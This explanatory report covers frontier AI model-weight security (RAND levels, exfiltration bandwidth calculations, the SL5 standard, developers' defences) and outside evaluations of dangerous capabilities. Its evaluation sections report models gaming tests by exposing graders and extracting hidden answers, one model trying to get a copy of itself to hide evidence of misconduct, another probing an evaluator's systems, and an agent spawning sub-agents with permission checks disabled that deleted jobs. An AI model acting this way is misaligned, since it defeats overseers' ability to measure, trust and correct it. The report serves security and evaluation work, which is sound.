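Network isolation removes the route that most hackers use. An SL4 system still has a few outside connections, but each passes through a simple device that can carry only requests to the model and the model's answers. To check the isolation, the company installs software inside the protected area that constantly tries to copy itself out. At SL5, the network has no outside connection, and several people must review anything that leaves on a disc or paper.

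A company cannot serve customers over the internet from a network with no connections. RAND proposes running the model inside a sealed hardware module, similar to those that guard the internet's most important encryption keys. The module would answer requests but have no function for releasing the weights. RAND knew of no working version in 2024, and the module's inclusion on Gekker and colleagues' list suggests that much work remains.

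### How long would it take to copy the weights?

The large size of model weights helps the defender because it makes them slow to copy. Suppose a model's weights occupy two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. An attacker could copy them in about 4.4 hours over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, but would need about 185 days at 1 megabit per second. If the hardware physically cannot carry more than 1 megabit per second, even an attacker who controls every computer inside cannot copy the weights faster.

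These estimates are too optimistic, because the thief may not need the whole file. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, but models still work reasonably well with 4-bit weights, which cuts the size to a quarter. Many models also consist of separate "expert" parts, some of which may be useful without the rest. RAND advises companies to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the actual size.

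Using several channels shortens the time further. In general, the time is the file size divided by the product of the reduction factor, the number of channels and the speed of each channel.

| What the thief copies | At 1 gigabit per second per channel | At 1 megabit per second per channel |
|---|---|---|
| Full two terabytes, one channel | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| 4-bit version, one channel | 1.1 hours | 46 days |
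| Version ten times smaller, one channel | 27 minutes | 18.5 days |
| Version ten times smaller, ten channels | 2.7 minutes | 1.9 days |

A limit on each connection therefore does little without a limit on the total. For SL4, RAND suggests that all connections together should carry no more than about five percent of the size of the weights per year. For the two-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25 kilobits per second. At that rate, a thief would need 20 years to take the full file but only two years to take a version one-tenth the size, so the company should calculate the limit from the smaller version's size.

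Small limits for each researcher can also add up to a large loss. In one of RAND's examples for SL3, each approved researcher may take out one gigabyte a month, with at most 50 such accounts. One dishonest researcher could remove 12 gigabytes a year, which is negligible. Together, the 50 accounts would allow 600 gigabytes a year, which is more than half of a one-terabyte model and far above the one percent a year that RAND suggests elsewhere for the same interface. An attacker would need to control every account to take that much, which might be possible for someone who had broken into the system that manages them.

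The experts argued heatedly about whether such limits are practical, and a rough calculation suggests why. At about four bytes per token of text, 25 kilobits per second carries around 800 tokens per second. That may be enough for a small research group, but it is far too little for a product with millions of users. Strict limits are therefore much more practical for a model the company uses internally than for one it sells.

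A bandwidth limit gives security staff time to notice a theft, though it does not detect one. It also makes the stolen model less valuable, because the model becomes more outdated during the copying.

### Why ideas are harder to protect than weights

An algorithmic insight may be short enough to remember, so limits on data flow do little to protect it. Participants in a workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held in May 2025 said that the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, is compact enough that someone could have given it away in an overheard phone call or at a party. With the help of 20 experts, the researchers extended the weights framework to insights, identifying 44 attack vectors and defining five "insight security levels".

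How easily an insight leaks depends on its size, how many people need it for their work, where it is recorded, and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. A complicated training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to steal than a short trick. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so a company cannot rely on securing only a few obviously valuable insights.

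Human risks also begin with much less capable attackers for insights than for weights. Bribery scores 1 for amateurs and lone professionals trying to steal weights. But the experts rated human intelligence and weaknesses in the company's staff and procedures as highly feasible routes to insights for every class of attacker, including OC1. An employee who talks too freely at a conference may also give an insight away without any attack.

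The lower levels consist of basic good practice. At the third, the company formally classifies its information, divides its networks and runs an insider-threat programme. The top two levels would change how researchers live and work, with isolated, shielded workplaces, vetting to government standards, and restrictions on travel and communication. These restrictions would have to cover far more of the staff than restrictions that protect model weights, since almost every researcher knows something worth stealing.

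A company may reasonably choose different security levels for its weights and its insights, for instance SL4 for the weights and only the second level for the insights. It cannot ignore the weights, because a thief who has them can work out some of the techniques behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights a company should keep secret. Strict compartments would slow the exchange of ideas that produces new insights, which could well do more harm than an occasional leak.

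### The SL5 Standard

RAND's 2024 study describes SL5 in outline. Thiergart and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, try to turn part of it into requirements that a company could implement. Version 0.1 of their standard is dated March 2026. Contributors named in the acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and a deputy chief information security officer of Anthropic, but they do not necessarily endorse everything in the standard.

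The SL5 standard is an "overlay" on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. The catalogue leaves many details open, and an overlay fills them in for a particular purpose. For example, the catalogue has a control for double-door entrances that stop people from following someone inside, but the organisation chooses where to put them. The SL5 overlay requires them at every entrance to the protected area. Companies that already follow the catalogue can easily see what is new. The overlay is not a government standard, and NIST has a separate project to write its own overlays for AI systems.

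Version 0.1 covers 43 controls in ten families, including access control, personnel, physical protection and the supply chain. The controls are for a network with no outside connections. Inside it, even more isolated areas called "weight enclaves" hold the weights, each within a single building. Only tested and signed code can run in an enclave, so nobody can write a program there. AI systems that run research experiments do so elsewhere on the network. Hardware limits the data leaving each enclave, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media. These limits could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, which Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question.

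Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that one manufacturer's mistake does not expose it. All outside data stays in a separate area while staff and software check it for hidden attacks, such as training examples designed to plant a behaviour in the model. Nobody yet knows how to detect such attacks reliably when the attacker is sophisticated.

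A company that cut itself off like this could not sell its best model online. The standard is mainly for a situation in which AI systems do most of a company's research and the model is worth more inside the company than outside it. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore concentrates on the work that takes longest.

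The building's walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, with shielding against stray signals and, wherever safety rules allow, no windows. The cabinets that hold the weights need their own 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts the power of an escaping signal ten-billion-fold. These features are far easier to design into a new data centre than to add to one full of running machines.

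Chips take even longer to change. Protection against a compromised server has to be designed into a chip before it is manufactured, so a developer cannot add it to chips it already owns. Such features take years to develop, and a developer that wants them in 2029 has to persuade chip makers to include them well before then.

The workforce is the third long-term problem, and perhaps the least certain to have a solution. The standard sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. People at the top level are interviewed, intensively monitored and rechecked every 13 months, and they accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the company. Building a vetting department takes time, as does finding enough people who can pass and will accept the conditions. Private companies also lack the legal powers and intelligence files that governments use for security clearances. Thiergart and colleagues doubt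 that private vetting can be good enough against the strongest states, and suggest that companies may need government help or new laws.

### Guidance, not a compliance regime

RAND meant its lists of measures as a starting point for security teams, and wrote that they are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A term like "SL3" can mean either that a system would probably stop an OC3 attacker or that a company has put in place the measures on the SL3 list. A company could put every measure in place and still be insecure because it set some of them up badly. It could also stop an OC3 attacker with a different set of measures.

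The levels are based more on expert judgement than on measurement. The feasibility scores represent what RAND calls a conceptual centre of the opinions it heard, rather than a calculated average, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 attacker.

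The evidence is mostly secret, so more interviews would not settle this. Several national security experts told RAND that the great majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. Scores based on known cases are therefore more likely to understate than to overstate what states can do. The scores also assume that the attacker is a foreign state acting in secret. A company would find it much harder to defend itself against its own government if that government were willing to use its powers at home.

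The scores are also from 2024, and RAND warned that some could change quickly. Since then, AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview have become good at finding unknown flaws in software. Ten criminals with such a model may now be able to do things that RAND expected only from a state. If so, the SL3 measures no longer stop everyone they were meant to stop, even at a company that has had them all in place since 2024.

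A company can protect the same model weights well in one setting and poorly in another, so it does not have a single security level. RAND considers five settings separately: training, research, internal use, public access through an API, and copies that run on another organisation's machines. A thief will choose the least protected copy, so a company that announces it has reached SL3 should also state which copies of the weights it means.

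## How secure are the leading developers now?

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the middle of RAND's five levels. A company at that level can probably stop a major criminal group but not a leading state-sponsored one.

The newspaper attributed the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify it, according to its account in Daily Sabah. Neither Reuters nor the other outlets that summarised the article named the assessors, said when they did the work, or said which copies of the weights the rating covers. "Just below SL3" could describe a company that lacks one measure everywhere, or one with good defences and a single weak data centre.

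Free Press Journal (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, as saying that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". This supports the rating, although Rosen may be relying on the same assessments.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI disputed the rating in the replies that the Greek news site Protothema reported. Anthropic came close to agreeing with the newspaper, saying that countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment. It also said that protecting the most powerful models was a matter of national security and required government and industry to cooperate. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, a reply that is compatible with almost any security level.

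The report came two days after the US National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a significant, though not immediate or widespread, threat to encryption. Models that can make such discoveries are obvious targets for foreign intelligence services.

### What the companies promise

Much of the available evidence concerns Anthropic because the company has published a good deal about its security. This does not suggest that its defences are worse than those of companies that publish less.

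Anthropic's own standard, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), is different from RAND's SL3. ASL-3 combines safeguards against misuse with security for the model weights, and Anthropic designed the security part to stop non-state attackers. In May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the standard's scope. RAND's SL3 is partly about insiders, so a company could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. The exclusion extends beyond Anthropic's own staff if "insiders" includes people at the cloud companies whose machines run Claude.

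Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The version in force since 8 July 2026 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Security it recommends for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep ASL-3 protections, or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
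| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Roughly SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams | Research projects on extreme security, and central logs of all critical AI development | Roughly SL4 |

Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for the most dangerous models, including its own, but promises only to meet a standard that doesn't cover state attackers. It says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally, because if one developer paused to improve its protections while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of development. But if Anthropic had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would have one soon, it would delay development until it could make a strong case that the risk was contained.

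The evidence on OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's promises is older. Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's study of model weights, criticised both companies in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. SL2 is not meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. Nevo also wrote that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely and more frequent.

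Nevo judged the 2025 versions of the frameworks, and companies revise them often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. A framework also sets only a minimum, so Google's actual defences may be much better than SL2.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compared developers' safety policies in 2025. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that each policy included a commitment to protect more dangerous models against more sophisticated thieves. Developers disagree about how dangerous a model must be before it needs a given level of protection. For models that could help with mass-casualty weapons, the levels range from SL2 in Google DeepMind's 2025 framework to roughly SL4 for the most severe cases on Anthropic's list.

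There is much less evidence about Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers. The rating in the Financial Times covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Elon Musk has said that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety, but this reveals little about how xAI protects its servers. Chinese developers that publish their weights have only their unreleased models, training methods and customer data left to protect.

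### What the companies report having done

OpenAI began tightening its security in 2024 and moved faster after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. Babel's Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article from July 2025 describes a policy of "information tenting". Employees working on the o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was also in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing it in shared office space. OpenAI also moved much of its technology onto offline systems, put fingerprint readers on some doors, and blocked any internet connection it had not specifically approved. These details, which came from people inside the company, suggest that OpenAI took seriously the theft of both ideas and model weights.

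Anthropic described its defences in the risk report it published in August 2026. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the document, lists ten controls:

- limits on how much data can leave the network
- approval by two people for access to the weights
- a list of approved programs, with all others blocked
- hardware security keys
- authorisation of individual devices
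- restrictions on where cloud storage can be
- hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts
- division of the network into separate segments
- central monitoring for unusual activity
- rejection of privileged operations from unapproved network locations

Several of these are on RAND's list for SL3. But Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without saying which, so readers can't tell whether the two-person rule, for instance, covers every copy of the weights or only some.

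Anthropic said it does not expect to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that chain together several unknown software flaws. It added that no frontier developer is secure against these attackers. Anthropic cannot inspect its competitors' defences, and the claim makes its own shortfall look better, but it is consistent with the reported rating for OpenAI.

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos Preview was valuable enough to attract well-funded attackers, and AI agents were doing more and more work inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company then moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and rotated some researchers out of model training. Product teams stopped developing most new features.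 Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. The company gives no figures, so the size of the reduction is unknown. It also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating. It retired old infrastructure and expanded monitoring of individual machines.

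The announcement came a month after Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during outside tests, but most of this security work predates the disclosure. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to those incidents, which happened on a contractor's systems.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to security, alignment, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including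 senior technical leaders. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, and that smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and it plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. Its staff have also repaired over 18,000 security flaws in the company's own systems. Amodei said this was typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry.

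That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the flaws were. Many may have been minor, and fixing them is an improvement. But thousands of flaws were present while the company was already applying its ASL-3 standard, and an attacker with a similar model could have looked for them too. We also can't infer from the number fixed how many remain.

### What have outsiders checked?

Outsiders have checked very little of this in public. The assessments behind the December rating may be the most thorough outside check so far, but nobody has published them, and they do not count as an outside check if the companies commissioned them or carried them out.

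Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, can request an independent review of the company's risk report, but thezvi notes that it had not done so when the report came out. In February and March, an outside tester from METR spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had fixed some of them by August. Because it targeted agent monitoring, the test did not show whether a hacker could copy the model weights.

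Security incidents also provide some evidence. According to Anthropic's account, relayed by rud.is, the unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in April involved contractors at data-labelling companies who used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an access key. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it had gone unnoticed for two weeks.

In a second case, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company was not logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of those deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs were gone, so it might have missed a thief who was careful not to delete anything. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no records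 to confirm this. New controls would very likely have blocked the agents' actions, although monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

### Why do developers stop short of SL4?

Part of the reason is that the company pays for security while other people bear much of the harm from a failure. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden flaw in an AI system for use in a future war. The flaw doesn't reduce the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little financial reason to look for it. This argument is weaker for theft, because the company loses something it spent a great deal to develop. But a theft might also help a hostile state build weapons, and the company would not pay for that damage.

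Competition makes the problem worse. According to Amodei, the leading US companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. A company that spends an extra half-year on security could fall from first place to last among its American competitors. Yet if it doesn't, a single theft could wipe out the American lead over China. A company that slows down bears the loss alone, though the industry and the country share the benefit. Anthropic's delay shows that a company can still give up some time on its own. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei described holding back models as causing "costly delays".

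A major drawback of tighter security is that it slows research. Rosen told the Financial Times that better security would require companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict what employees can see. Researchers rely on running new code quickly, reading each other's results and downloading tools from the internet.

Anthropic has been trying to estimate this cost. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes a plan for a small prototype of its research environment under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical protection. The company planned to list the necessary components, with estimates of cost and time, by 15 May, but postponed this to 30 September so that staff could work on more ordinary security improvements. By May, early discussions had also made it sceptical that isolated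 networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says it broadly completed this work. It built prototype environments and ran jobs in them to measure the loss of productivity, but has not given a figure. It did not concentrate on physical security, which is among the slowest things to change. Its next steps are to put some of the controls into normal use and to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". Its main security goal is to achieve a strong majority of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. Nothing in the public version implies that meeting this goal would bring Anthropic to SL4.

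Supply chains are a further obstacle because no developer makes everything it uses. Nevo notes that a leading AI company's code can run to billions of lines, far more than security staff can check by hand. Anthropic is replacing some outside software with its own, which Claude helps to write. This removes some suppliers that an attacker could go through, but new code has its own flaws, and Claude is writing part of the code that will protect its successors. Anthropic also expects its exposure to grow as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies.

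Finally, companies lack information about the attackers. The US government knows far more than they do about what foreign intelligence services have tried and which methods worked, but much of that information is classified. A company deciding whether to shield a building against stray electronic signals, for example, has to guess whether an attacker would really try to exploit them. Rosen argues that developers would benefit from classified threat assessments and the government's expertise.

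Despite these difficulties, Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the Financial Times that the companies "could do a lot more" and that the government should require it. This seems right at least for the gap between the companies' present security and a solid SL3, because RAND's measures for that level do not depend on secret intelligence or on technology that does not yet exist.

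### The proposal for a national push to SL5

Nevo's essay proposes that the US government lead a two-to-three-year sprint to make SL5 possible. The White House would coordinate the work across the defence, energy and commerce departments, the intelligence agencies and the main science funders. The aim, which Nevo calls "optionality", is for the country to have the tools ready in case AI systems become critical to national security, without having to use them all at once.

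The plan has five parts:

- **Software.** The NSA would help companies audit their code and everything it depends on. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure programs and to prove mathematically that important ones behave as intended.
- **Hardware.** The government would pay to bring its technology against tampering and stray signals into commercial chips, including some technology that it has so far been reluctant to share. It would also trace where AI hardware and software come from, and might build up reserves of critical components.
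- **People.** Agencies would design background checks for staff with sensitive access. This may need changes to employment law, for which Nevo cites the rules for nuclear power as a precedent.
- **Buildings.** After a feasibility study, the government would build small pilot sites that can run models but not train them. Full-scale secure data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would operate them, as at the Department of Energy's national laboratories.
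- **Operations.** Every quarter, the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems with unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and stolen employee logins. Intelligence agencies would also collect information on threats to AI companies and share it with cleared staff.

The buildings are the most ambitious part and probably the hardest for companies to build alone. In Nevo's view, no existing site allows full use of a frontier model while also defending it against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. In an emergency, a pilot site could also securely house a model whose developer discovered its dangerous abilities only after training.

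The essay says little about state control, which is perhaps the most serious objection. If the weights are in a government-owned building, officials could restrict the developer's access to its own model or demand to use it themselves. Anthropic's industry recommendations call for controls that would bind even a company's chief executive. A government site would need equally strong limits on officials, and finding someone to enforce them would be much harder.

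Secrecy is a related problem. The agencies would probably classify the results of their attacks, so the public might know less about a company's security than it does now from newspaper leaks. Outside evaluators might need clearances before they could test a model, which would exclude many academics and most foreigners. An agency that finds a valuable flaw in common software may also prefer to keep it secret and use it for spying.

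The companies could also lose researchers because of vetting. Babel mentions concern about growing xenophobia in American technology companies, which employ many people of Asian origin. If checks excluded people mainly because of where they or their relatives were born, the United States could lose more knowledge through departures than it kept from spies.

Nevo emphasizes that using a secure site would be optional, which is a reasonable answer to the worry about slowing research. It is a weaker answer to the worry about control, because a government that has spent tens of billions of dollars on such a site will be tempted to require its use.

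An international agreement could reduce how much security developers need. Anthropic suggests in its policy that developers bound by a credible safety regime would not need to guard their weights against each other. But no such regime exists yet, and countries would need a way to check each other's compliance. Nevo also thinks each part of the sprint is worth doing on its own, so the government could share threat intelligence and lend its red teams to developers now, without owning a data centre or holding anyone's weights.

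## How do outsiders test a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour?

Outside evaluators choose a threat and represent it with tasks that a model can pass or fail. They obtain a suitable version of the model, help it perform as well as it can, and score the results. They then compare the scores with those of people or earlier models, and report their findings and the limits of those findings. The evaluators' choices can change the result a great deal. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, one decision about scoring changed the main result from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours.

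### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR was concerned about a catastrophic loss of human control over AI. A model that could do AI research without people would make this more likely, because it could help build successors faster than anyone could check them. METR considered whether the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. METR mostly tested abilities, because it thinks limited ability does more than good behaviour to keep current models from causing such a catastrophe.

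METR used software tasks as a substitute for running a whole research laboratory. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. A model that fails the longer tasks, after a fair chance, probably cannot automate AI research. Passing them all is weaker evidence that it can, because the model might still be unable to choose a good research question.

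OpenAI gave METR access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, which, judging by its name, lacked the usual guardrails. Evaluators need one because a refusal is scored as a failure even if the model could have done the task. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, which can show whether the model solved a problem, guessed, or held back on purpose. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its coding tool, and updated answers to METR's questionnaire about risks.

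To act on a computer, a model needs a "harness", the software that gives it instructions, runs its commands and returns the results. METR used one called ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. METR then calculated the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The calculation fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

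p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so a horizon of 11 hours means that the model has a 50% chance of success on a task that takes a person 11 hours. It does not mean that the model works for 11 hours, or that it can do everything an expert can do in that time.

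GPT-5.6 Sol made this calculation unusually hard because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with ReAct. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
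|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. Counting cheating as failure probably underrates the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly if no shortcut had existed, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

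METR nevertheless concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors and did not reach the Critical threshold. METR based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion seems reasonable, but it depends partly on OpenAI's own figures and on the assumption that progress had not suddenly jumped.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text before publication. METR's informal understanding was that these teams would check only for confidential information, and it didn't change its conclusions or tone in response to their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

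METR also found the model's bad behaviour somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had told it about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR thought a company that notices and reports such incidents would probably also notice something worse. It would worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved, because training might have taught that model to avoid detection. The argument is plausible, but it means few results would be clearly good news.

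### How far can a model get in a cyberattack?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested AI models' hacking abilities since 2023. Its simpler tests are "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness to find a hidden string of characters. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

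A real attack requires many such steps in the right order, so AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model starts inside and must take over. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The other, "Cooling Tower", includes industrial control equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results from May 2026 for GPT-5.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview.

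| Model | Completed "The Last Ones" | Completed "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | never | never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | never |

Partial progress is also informative. On "The Last Ones", Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, and the first version of Mythos Preview completed 22. That version failed "Cooling Tower" because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so testers learned little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The later version, also called Mythos Preview, did much better, so an outside test of an early version may underestimate the model that customers eventually receive.

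AISI can switch off the developers' filters against hacking, and in some tests it also gives the model internet access, to reproduce the conditions of a capable human attacker. The ranges are also easier than many real targets because they have no defenders trying to stop the attack, and the model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. The results are good evidence that Mythos Preview could take over a small, poorly protected network once inside, but they don't show whether it could do the same to a bank.

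To track progress, AISI calculates a time horizon similar to METR's, but requires 80 percent reliability and limits the model to 2.5 million tokens per task. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The horizon would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

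AISI has few tasks hard enough to measure such models, with only six that take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. A time horizon is hard to estimate for a model that rarely fails. It is also uncertain how long the tasks take people, because AISI has timed experts on only a little over a third of them and relies on estimates for the rest.

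Harder tests can still show differences between the newest models. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, evaluated GPT-6 Astra with its developer, OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

Comparing models can also inform security decisions. In July 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacked about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. This gap gives a rough idea of how long after a closed model's release the public can download a model with similar hacking skills.

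### How the set-up changes the score

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) advises evaluators to decide what claim they want to support before they choose a harness. To measure a model's capability, they should give it the best tools and largest budget a capable user might reasonably have. To compare two models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for both, even if this understates what each could do. To test safeguards, they should imitate the strongest realistic attacker.

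Changing only the token budget can change a test result. When AISI raised the limit on its cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising at the new limit. OpenAI recommends presenting such a score as a lower bound on the model's ability. It also wants evaluators to consider the expected cost of each success. For example, if each attempt costs $100 and only 5 percent work, a success costs $2,000 on average, which many criminals could afford.

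OpenAI lists five problems that can make a score misleading:

- **Reward hacking:** the model exploits a shortcut, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.
- **Contamination:** the model saw the answers in training or finds them online during the test.
- **Refusals:** the model declines tasks it could have done.
- **Broken problems:** a missing file or an unfair scoring rule makes a task impossible, or an exposed answer makes it too easy.
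- **Sandbagging:** the model underperforms on purpose.

Some problems in testing raise a model's score and others lower it, so readers cannot correct a result unless the evaluators describe their checks. METR's test of GPT-5.4 first gave a time horizon of about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after people reviewed the successes and stopped counting those achieved by reward hacking.

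Reviewing test transcripts for cheating is laborious, but asking the model is no substitute. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) used an automated monitor to look for cheating in hacking tests and found that every model examined had tried it. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others. When AISI asked the models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and their chains of thought often contained no mention of it. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. AISI staff read transcripts by hand before publishing any capability result. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has built a tool to search its old transcripts for cheating.

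OpenAI's advice is mostly sound, and following it tends to make models look more dangerous, which does not obviously serve the company's commercial interests. One recommendation, to run at least a baseline test of OpenAI's models with Codex, makes evaluators more reliant on the company. This is reasonable because many customers use Codex, but evaluators also need harnesses that they understand and control.

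Developers' reports have often left out details that readers need. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared companies' reports with STREAM, a list of what a report on chemical or biological tests should disclose. For one test of laboratory protocols, OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most five of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23.

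### Using experts to judge biological risk

Written questions test only part of what someone needs to know to make a biological weapon, and nobody can measure the risk by asking a model to make one. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI therefore recruited a panel of specialists and gave them a helpful-only model. Each specialist devised a biological scenario, worked through it with the model from beginning to end, and scored how useful the model's guidance would be to an expert like themselves and to a novice. They also identified where the model gave real help with a particular step and where it only summarised general knowledge.

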